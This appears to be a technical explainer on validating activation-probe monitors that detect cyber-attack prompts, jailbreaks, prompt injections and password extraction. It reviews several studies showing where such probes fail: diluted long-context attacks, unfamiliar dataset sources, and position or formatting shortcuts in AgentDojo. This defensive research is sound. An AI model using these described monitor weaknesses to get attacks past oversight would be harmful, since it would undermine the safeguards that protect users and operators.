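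The paired comparison of held-out losses described earlier avoids all of these problems because it makes no assumption about how the developer trained the probes. Suppose raising the polynomial's order by one lowers the loss by an average of 0.01 over 1,700 prompts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The average is 1.65 standard errors above zero, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. If related prompts produce a design effect of 2, the figure falls to 1.17. The comparison also requires held-out prompts that were not used to choose the rank, layer or training settings.

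### Short and long prompts to Gemini

Even a valid comparison on held-out data can lead to the wrong choice of probe if the prompts in deployment differ from the held-out ones. Kramár and colleagues had this problem with their cyber-attack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on short prompts because storing and loading the activations of very long ones is expensive, but the harmless prompts in their long-context tests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

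The main architectures differ in how they turn token activations into one score:

- The mean linear probe gives every token a linear score and averages the scores.
- The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights, but takes the highest value of an exponential moving average over the prompt.
- The attention probe passes each token's activations through a small network, then computes a weighted average in which the weights also depend on the activations. It has several heads, each with its own weights.
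- MultiMax replaces the weighted average with each head's highest token score, and adds up the results.
- The rolling attention probe computes weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest.

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack each score 10 and all other tokens score -1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2, so the mean probe detects the attack. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is about -1. Even an attention probe that gives each attack token about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one scores only -0.4 on the long prompt. Taking the maximum gives 10 in both cases, but it can also cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores 10 by chance, about 59 per cent of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens will set off an alarm.

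### How the Gemini study selected its probes

For each architecture, Kramár and colleagues trained probes from 100 random seeds on 3,175 prompts and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also used validation data to choose the decision threshold, by minimising a weighted error:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 5 for missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the largest weight because real attacks are rare. The validation data contained only short prompts. The test data also included long prompts, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks (attacks rewritten to get past safeguards).

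| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Moving-average linear | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

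The published test errors match the error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the test error would be about 12.3 per cent for the mean linear probe, 7.3 per cent for the attention probe and 4.2 per cent for the rolling probe. The rolling probe's advantage over the other two would be larger than published.

The best probe on familiar data was not the best on shifted data. On the two short test datasets that correspond to the validation data, the stated weights give an error of about 1.2 per cent for the attention probe and 1.4 for the rolling one. The attention probe then missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. On a separate group of public classification tasks, where training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe was again at least as good as any other. It had a median AUC of 0.983, against 0.979 for the rolling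 probe. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

Training the attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem, so a lack of capacity had not caused its failure. This training took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts alone. The rolling probe, trained without long prompts, performed nearly as well because it combined tokens differently.

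Adding heads did not reliably help. Doubling MultiMax's heads from 10 to 20 raised its false-alarm rate on long prompts from 7.8 to 82.1 per cent and its test error from 5.4 to 38.1 per cent. The rolling probe's test error barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.7 per cent. The extra heads have very few parameters compared with the network that processes the activations, so one could not predict MultiMax's failure from a parameter count.

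The comparison may also exaggerate the advantage of non-linear probes. On the public tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings they tuned for larger probes. The same settings could have weakened the linear probes in the Gemini experiments. Better training still wouldn't stop an average from diluting a short attack.

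Choosing the best of 100 seeds typically lowered test error by 0.3 points, whereas the gap between the mean linear probe and the best architecture was nearly 4 points. For one architecture, the seed with the best validation loss did worse on the test data than the median seed. The researchers used test results to choose the rolling probe for further experiments, so its reported error is probably slightly too low. When the seeds were resampled, the rolling probe beat the attention probe more than 99 per cent of the time. Resampling accounts for variation between training runs, but does not test whether the result would hold for other attacks.

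The test data also contains groups of related prompts. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are rewritings of a much smaller set of attacks, so their effective sample size is far below 17,108. The researchers did remove one serious overlap by excluding the 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts whose requests also appeared in the short training data, which left 436.

### An automated search over 2,500 architectures

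Kramár and colleagues also searched for architectures with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful programs so far. The search started from an attention probe and produced about 2,500 candidates. An early candidate was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final one added gates that scale the token scores, used both the highest and the lowest values, and had extra penalties on its weights. Its test error was 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 for the early candidate and 3.5 for the attention probe. The final candidate tied with the rolling probe when the researchers resampled the seeds.

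Like the earlier choice among twenty guessing probes, a search of this size can over-fit the validation set. If all 2,500 candidates were equally good and their validation errors had a standard deviation of half a point, the best would look about 1.7 points better than average. Kramár and colleagues suspect that an early improvement in their search came partly from such noise, because the gain was smaller on the test data than on the validation data. They reduced the noise by training each candidate with several seeds, and recommend tracking results that the search does not optimise.

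The search also used some long prompts as feedback, although the main experiments reserved long prompts for testing. To check whether this had distorted the results, the researchers retrained the chosen architectures on the final training data and tried them on a different language model, Gemma 2 9B, with the public datasets. The final architecture's median AUC was 0.983, the same as the attention probe's. The search is therefore unlikely to have found only quirks of the Gemini validation set. But the public texts were short, so the check can't rule out over-fitting to the long prompts.

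### From synthetic prompts to real ones

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, deliberately widened the gap between training and test data. Their probes predict whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, for example because someone is asking for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic prompts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six external datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with chatbots. All the probes read activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B.

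The six probes compared differ in how they combine tokens. Five use a single vector of 8,192 weights and take the mean score, the maximum, the last token's score, the highest rolling mean, or a "softmax" average that gives high-scoring tokens more influence. The sixth, an attention probe, doubles the number of weights by learning a second vector that determines how much each token counts.

The attention probe had the highest average AUC on development data, at over 0.95, so the researchers used it for most later experiments. On the test data, the softmax probe scored slightly higher with half as many weights, and the mean probe was only a little worse than either. The attention probe's extra vector therefore made almost no difference with the full training set. When training data were scarce, the mean probe did best.

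More relevant data improved performance more reliably than a more flexible probe did. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting helped. With more of these examples, the probes beat Llama 3.3 70B, the best prompted language model in the comparison. Synthetic data still helped when 256 deployment examples were available.

McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer by fivefold cross-validation on the synthetic data, which again raises the problem of grouped prompts. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from invented situations, in pairs of one high-stakes and one low-stakes prompt. Prompts from the same situation share a label, while the paired prompt has the opposite label. If folds split these groups, memorising a situation can raise or lower the validation score, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Keeping each pair of situations in one fold would remove this bias.

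The development data had a different limitation, which was that they came from only four of the six external datasets. They tested the move from synthetic to real text but left two sources unseen. The attention probe did worse than all the language-model monitors on one of these, the mental health posts, but beat all of them except Llama 3.3 70B on the other, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's mistakes. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand and found substantial agreement.

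### Validation scores on 113 tasks

Selection by validation score can also fail because there are too many candidates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained five types of probe with 10 settings each: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a multilayer network. They used validation AUC to choose the best setting of each type and then the best type, and measured only the final choice on test data.

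They then added probes based on sparse autoencoders to the candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differ most between the two classes in the training data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they selected one of the new probes by validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly.

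Adding a worse candidate can lower test performance in this way even though developers never have to choose it. Suppose the best existing probe has a true AUC of 0.92, the new one has 0.91, and the difference between their validation scores has a standard deviation of 0.02. Developers who choose the probe with the higher validation score will then pick the worse one 31 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected true AUC of their choice by 0.003. The noise is larger with small validation sets, so a longer list of candidates carries more risk.

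Using more features improved the average test AUC of the sparse-autoencoder probes, but increasing the size of the autoencoder made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues used test results from this preliminary comparison to choose which autoencoders to keep. This gave the probes a small unfair advantage, but they still did not improve the overall selection. They also gave no average benefit when training data were scarce or one class was rare, although validation chose them on up to 40 tasks in some of these experiments.

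When the researchers added wrong labels or changed the kind of text, the validation data no longer represented the test data, so they stopped selecting by validation score and compared logistic regression directly with one fixed sparse-autoencoder probe. With wrong labels, the sparse-autoencoder probe was no better than logistic regression, and on eight tasks with altered texts, such as translations, it often generalised worse. Cutting it from eight features to one improved performance on two of the three altered tasks they examined more closely, but the third needed all eight. The right number of features therefore depended on how the text changed, and couldn't be determined from ordinary validation data.

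## Leaving out whole datasets when testing prompt-attack probes

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests how well a probe handles text from an unfamiliar source. The developer trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. This is grouped cross-validation with datasets as the groups. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to probes that detect malicious prompts, and the probes scored much lower than they did in ordinary cross-validation.

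The benchmark combines 18 public datasets. Of its roughly 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent are malicious. Some of these ask directly for harmful content, some are jailbreaks, and some try to extract a secret password. Others are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text so that a language model reading it will follow them instead of its user's request. The harmless prompts include office emails and everyday questions. Two datasets use the same password set-up, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 groups.

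The main probe is a logistic regression on the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message. Fomin scores it by AUC, the share of pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt that the probe ranks correctly, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Evaluation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Fivefold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six of the datasets | 0.997 |
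| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

Leaving whole datasets out of training raises the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. The official test sets don't show this increase because they come from the same sources as the training data. Across four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models), AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation than under ordinary cross-validation.

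### Dataset identity as a shortcut

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. For these eleven, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. Suppose a probe detected only which dataset each prompt came from, and scored the prompt by the share of attacks in that dataset. It would have an accuracy of 90 per cent and an AUC of 0.97 in ordinary cross-validation, but it could not tell attacks from harmless prompts in a new dataset.

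A probe can use a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut for detecting attacks, because the dataset can usually be identified from the prompt's activations. Fomin trained a classifier to name each prompt's source, and it was right 89 per cent of the time from the activations and 96.6 per cent from the features of a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. In ordinary cross-validation, every fold contains prompts from every source, so the shortcut works as well on the held-out prompts as on the training prompts. Relying on it is over-fitting only if the probe is meant to monitor prompts from new sources.

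The gap also appears on datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. It averaged 12.5 points of accuracy on five of the six mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA because 95 per cent of its prompts are attacks. The largest gap, 25.4 points, was on Jayavibhav. Half of that dataset's prompts are malicious, so recognising the source doesn't help a probe predict the label, but a probe trained on part of the dataset can still learn how its creators phrased their attacks and what they counted as an attack.

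Fomin also looked for individual shortcut features, using a measure called retention. For feature $j$,

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the datasets and 0.4 without one of them, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 28 to 44 per cent of the most heavily weighted sparse-autoencoder features were shortcuts, depending on the language model. The cut-off matters a great deal. For Llama, a limit of 0.3 gives 14 per cent and a limit of 0.7 gives 56 per cent.

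Removing the shortcut features barely changed the average AUC on the held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that these features don't explain the gap, which persists because the datasets differ. An attack in an unfamiliar style can be hard to detect even for a probe that uses no shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify the dataset, also failed to close the gap. One difficulty is that these directions partly overlap with the ones that separate attacks from harmless prompts.

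### A linear probe against a multilayer one

Fomin also trained a multilayer probe with 512 hidden units and about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the multilayer probe had an AUC of 0.841 and the linear probe 0.912, which looks like a simple case of over-fitting by the larger probe. Fomin doesn't report the multilayer probe's score under ordinary cross-validation, so the result doesn't show that ordinary cross-validation would have picked the wrong probe. It could have favoured the larger probe by at most 0.004, because the linear probe already scored 0.996.

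The accuracies on each held-out dataset, measured at a threshold of 0.5, give a different impression. On a dataset of only attacks, accuracy is the share of attacks caught, and on a harmless dataset it is the share of prompts not flagged.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear | Multilayer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail | injections in emails | 71.4 | 45.8 | -25.6 |
| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 55.8 | 45.6 | -10.2 |
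| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 60.1 | -3.0 |
| Enron | harmless emails | 82.6 | 81.1 | -1.5 |
| Qualifire | mixed | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| 10k Prompts | harmless | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 |
| Dolly | harmless | 99.6 | 99.8 | +0.2 |
| Deepset | mixed | 77.7 | 78.4 | +0.7 |
| SafeGuard | mixed | 96.7 | 97.4 | +0.7 |
| OpenOrca | harmless | 98.0 | 98.9 | +0.9 |
| WildJailbreak | mostly jailbreaks | 78.6 | 79.6 | +1.0 |
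| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 98.9 | 100.0 | +1.1 |
| SoftAge | harmless | 95.1 | 96.4 | +1.3 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 42.8 | 44.8 | +2.0 |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 79.4 | 84.4 | +5.0 |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 90.8 | 97.1 | +6.3 |
| Jayavibhav | mixed | 69.1 | 75.6 | +6.5 |

The multilayer probe wins on 11 datasets, loses on 4 and ties on 2, but its mean accuracy is 0.9 points lower, mainly because of LLMail. Without LLMail, the multilayer probe would be 0.7 points ahead on average.

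The 17 differences have a standard deviation of 7.4 points. If each dataset counts as one observation, the standard error of the mean difference is $7.4/\sqrt{17} \approx 1.8$ points, and a 95 per cent interval runs from about -4.7 to +2.9, which includes zero. The count of wins and losses is also inconclusive, since 15 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12 per cent of the time. Both calculations are rough because any two held-out tests use probes that share 15 of their 16 training datasets.

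The LLMail result also depends heavily on where the activations are read. When Fomin read them at the last token of the formatted prompt instead of at the end of the user's message, the linear probe's accuracy on this dataset fell from 71.4 to 29.1 per cent. Reading them from layer 27 instead of layer 31 raised it to 84.0 per cent. Neither choice affects the probe's capacity, but the change of token moved the score by more than the 25.6 points between the two probes.

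Even so, discarding LLMail as an outlier would be wrong. A developer whose monitor will screen emails has good reason to give LLMail extra weight, and the linear probe did better on all three datasets that contain emails. The other datasets may matter more for a chatbot that doesn't read emails.

### Rows or datasets as the units

Fomin gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.911 to 0.915 for the linear probe's AUC and 0.839 to 0.843 for the multilayer probe's. The intervals are so narrow because the formula treats all 105,034 prompts as independent. They show roughly how much each AUC would vary with fresh prompts from the same 17 datasets, but not how much it would vary with 17 other datasets, which a developer needs to know before choosing a probe for new sources.

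The effect of treating datasets rather than prompts as the units is easier to calculate for accuracy. Averaged over all 105,000 prompts, accuracy is 81.8 per cent for the linear probe and 80.1 per cent for the multilayer one. If the prompts were independent and the probes disagreed on 10 per cent of them, the standard error of this difference would be 0.1 points, and the linear probe's lead of 1.7 points would be about 17 times as large. With datasets as the units, the standard error is about 2.6 points, which is larger than the lead. The effective sample size for this comparison is therefore about 150, because that many independent prompts would give the same precision.

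These calculations don't overturn the difference in AUC, because accuracy counts errors at a single threshold and AUC depends on how the prompts are ranked across all thresholds. Calculating a standard error for the AUC difference, with datasets as the units, would require every prompt's score from both probes. With those scores, one could draw 17 datasets at random with replacement, recompute both AUCs, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference varied.

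Fomin calculates the AUC in this evaluation by pooling the scores from all 17 held-out tests, each of which used a different probe. In about 98 per cent of the pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that the AUC compares, the two prompts come from different datasets and were scored by different probes. Suppose one probe scores the attack in its held-out dataset at 0.9 and the harmless prompt at 0.6, while a second probe scores the attack in another dataset at 0.4 and the harmless prompt at 0.1. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the second attack scores lower than the first harmless prompt.

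A pooled AUC therefore penalises a type of probe whose scores shift up or down depending on which dataset is left out. Part of this penalty is fair, because a deployed monitor applies one threshold to text from many sources, and score shifts between sources cause errors. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold for the linear probe ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. But a deployed monitor is a single probe, so differences between the 17 probes don't affect it, and the pooled AUC can't separate those differences from shifts between sources.

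### A second benchmark with 29 datasets

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the evaluation with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. The 29 include all 18 of Fomin's datasets, and Fomin is an author of both papers, so this extends the earlier work rather than checking it independently. They trained five types of probe on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Two are linear: one reads only the end of the user's message, and the other averages the last 16 tokens. The other three are non-linear and read the whole message. Two of those three, the attention probe and MultiMax, follow designs from the Gemini study.

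In ordinary cross-validation, all five were more than 99 per cent accurate, which left less than a point between them. Leaving out datasets gave a much wider range of scores:

| Probe | Pooled AUC | Mean AUC per dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message | 0.796 | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.845 | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Multilayer | 0.747 | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.810 | 0.918 | 81.0% |
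| MultiMax | 0.839 | 0.879 | 82.1% |

The AUCs come from the seven datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. A different probe scores best on each measure. The multilayer probe has the lowest pooled AUC, but its mean AUC per dataset is higher than that of the linear probe at the end of the message. David and colleagues conclude that non-linear probes keep their ranking within each held-out dataset but produce scores that aren't comparable between tests. This may also explain part of the gap between 0.912 and 0.841 in Fomin's study, though the multilayer probe there read a single token and this one reads every token.

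The choice of held-out dataset mattered more than the type of probe. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across datasets, while the five probes' average accuracies differed by at most 5 points. The ranking of the probes also changed from dataset to dataset. On AgentDojo, a set of attacks on simulated assistants, the multilayer probe was 84.0 per cent accurate and MultiMax was 28.4 per cent accurate. On BIPIA, MultiMax led by 58.5 to 32.9. On SafeGuard, the linear probe at the end of the message was the most accurate.

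APIGen-MT is a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools over several turns. When it was left out of the training data, all five types of probe flagged more than 97 per cent of its conversations as attacks. This may be because most of the remaining long conversations with tools in the training data contained attacks.

Simple changes to the linear probe achieved much of the gain from the more elaborate probes without extra capacity. Averaging the last 16 tokens, which adds no weights, raised its accuracy by 2.5 points, more than half of MultiMax's lead. David and colleagues also added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations at its end. This raised the linear probe's accuracy from 77.5 to 81.5 per cent, better than the attention probe and nearly as good as MultiMax.

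The results for a dataset also depend on the other datasets in the collection and on how the probe is trained. A linear probe that reads the end of the message had an accuracy of 63.1 per cent on BIPIA in Fomin's study and 40.4 per cent in this one. The later study used eleven more training datasets and different training settings, and we can't separate the effects of these changes using the published figures.

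### Matched negatives

If a probe learns the wrong distinction because its training data don't rule it out, a developer can change the data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied probes for an AI agent that reads emails, files and web pages. Just before the agent acts, the probe is used to detect whether the text the agent has just read contains an injection. The data came from AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency.

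In the usual training data, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so attacks tend to come at particular points and to follow longer text. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers describing only position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations.

They then built harmless examples that match the attacks more closely. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the formatting of the attack but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. They added both to the training data, along with other moments from clean conversations and some attacks in plain text, so that neither position nor formatting would predict the label. The test examples also included harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring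 a laptop to a meeting. No probe had been trained on these.

The table gives the percentage of each kind of harmless text that set off a false alarm, as a median over six language models:

| Linear probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual data | 80 | 98 | 90 |
| L2 penalty, usual data | 59 | 95 | 81 |
| L2 penalty, matched data | 17 | 11 | 33 |

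All three are linear probes on the same kind of activations, so the number of weights doesn't explain the improvement. Changing the fitting procedure, which included a fixed L2 penalty, reduced false alarms on clean twins by 21 points but on look-alikes by only 3. The matched data reduced them by a further 42 and 84 points, respectively. A penalty can't identify which of two equally predictive patterns is the right one. If formatting predicts the label perfectly in the training data, a restricted probe can use it as easily as a flexible one.

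Adding each kind of example mostly removed the shortcut it targeted. When Kale and Vishwanath added only clean twins to the usual data, the probe flagged 22 per cent of clean twins but 89 per cent of look-alikes. When they added only look-alikes, it flagged 12 per cent of look-alikes and 37 per cent of clean twins.

In these familiar applications, the probe caught nearly all the attacks. It did less well when the researchers trained it on two of the four applications and tested it on the other two. False alarms stayed low, at 6 per cent of clean twins and 10 per cent of look-alikes, but it now flagged 58 per cent of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95 per cent. Part of the problem was the threshold, because the probe's scores were lower overall in new applications. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, with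 an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78.

This experiment also shows that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can't reveal shortcuts that the held-out data shares with the training data. With the usual test data, the regression on position and length reached an AUC of at least 0.91 even on applications left out of its training. AgentDojo inserts its injections in much the same way in every application, so the shortcut still works when a developer holds out a whole application.

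### Choosing capacity with a small number of datasets

A developer could use leave-one-dataset-out scores to choose a probe's width or penalty, but 17 datasets give little precision. If new datasets varied as much as Fomin's, the developer would need about 55 of them to bring the standard error of the difference down to 1 point, enough to detect a true difference of 2 points about half the time. Adding prompts to the existing datasets would barely help.

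The chosen probe's score would also be too high, like any score used for selection. The remedy is to set one dataset aside, choose the capacity by leaving out each of the other 16 in turn, train a probe of that capacity on all 16, and test it on the one set aside. Repeating this for all 17 datasets takes 561 training runs for two candidates, instead of 34. That is practical for a linear probe, but much less so for a fine-tuned language model.

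The boundaries between datasets are partly arbitrary. Fomin merged the two password datasets. If they had been kept apart, a probe tested on the smaller one would have trained on thousands of prompts from the same set-up, and the test would have been much easier. Holding out the merged dataset removes the benchmark's only collection devoted to password extraction, so the probe is tested on a kind of attack it has hardly seen. A probe tested on AdvBench can still learn about harmful requests from HarmBench. An average over all 17 tests mixes these easy and hard cases in proportions that depend on which datasets people happened to publish. Fomin also tried holding out whole categories of attack, which is less arbitrary but leaves even fewer groups.

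Real traffic may not resemble any of the groups. Attacks make up 47 per cent of Fomin's benchmark but are rare among ordinary users' prompts, so a false-alarm rate that hardly affects accuracy on the benchmark could overwhelm the people who review a monitor's alerts. New attacks also keep appearing. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released text classifiers on one familiar dataset and then applied them to other kinds of attack, where they missed between 1 and 97 per cent. Two classifiers from the same family, one about four times the size of the other, both missed the same kind of injection hidden in documents.
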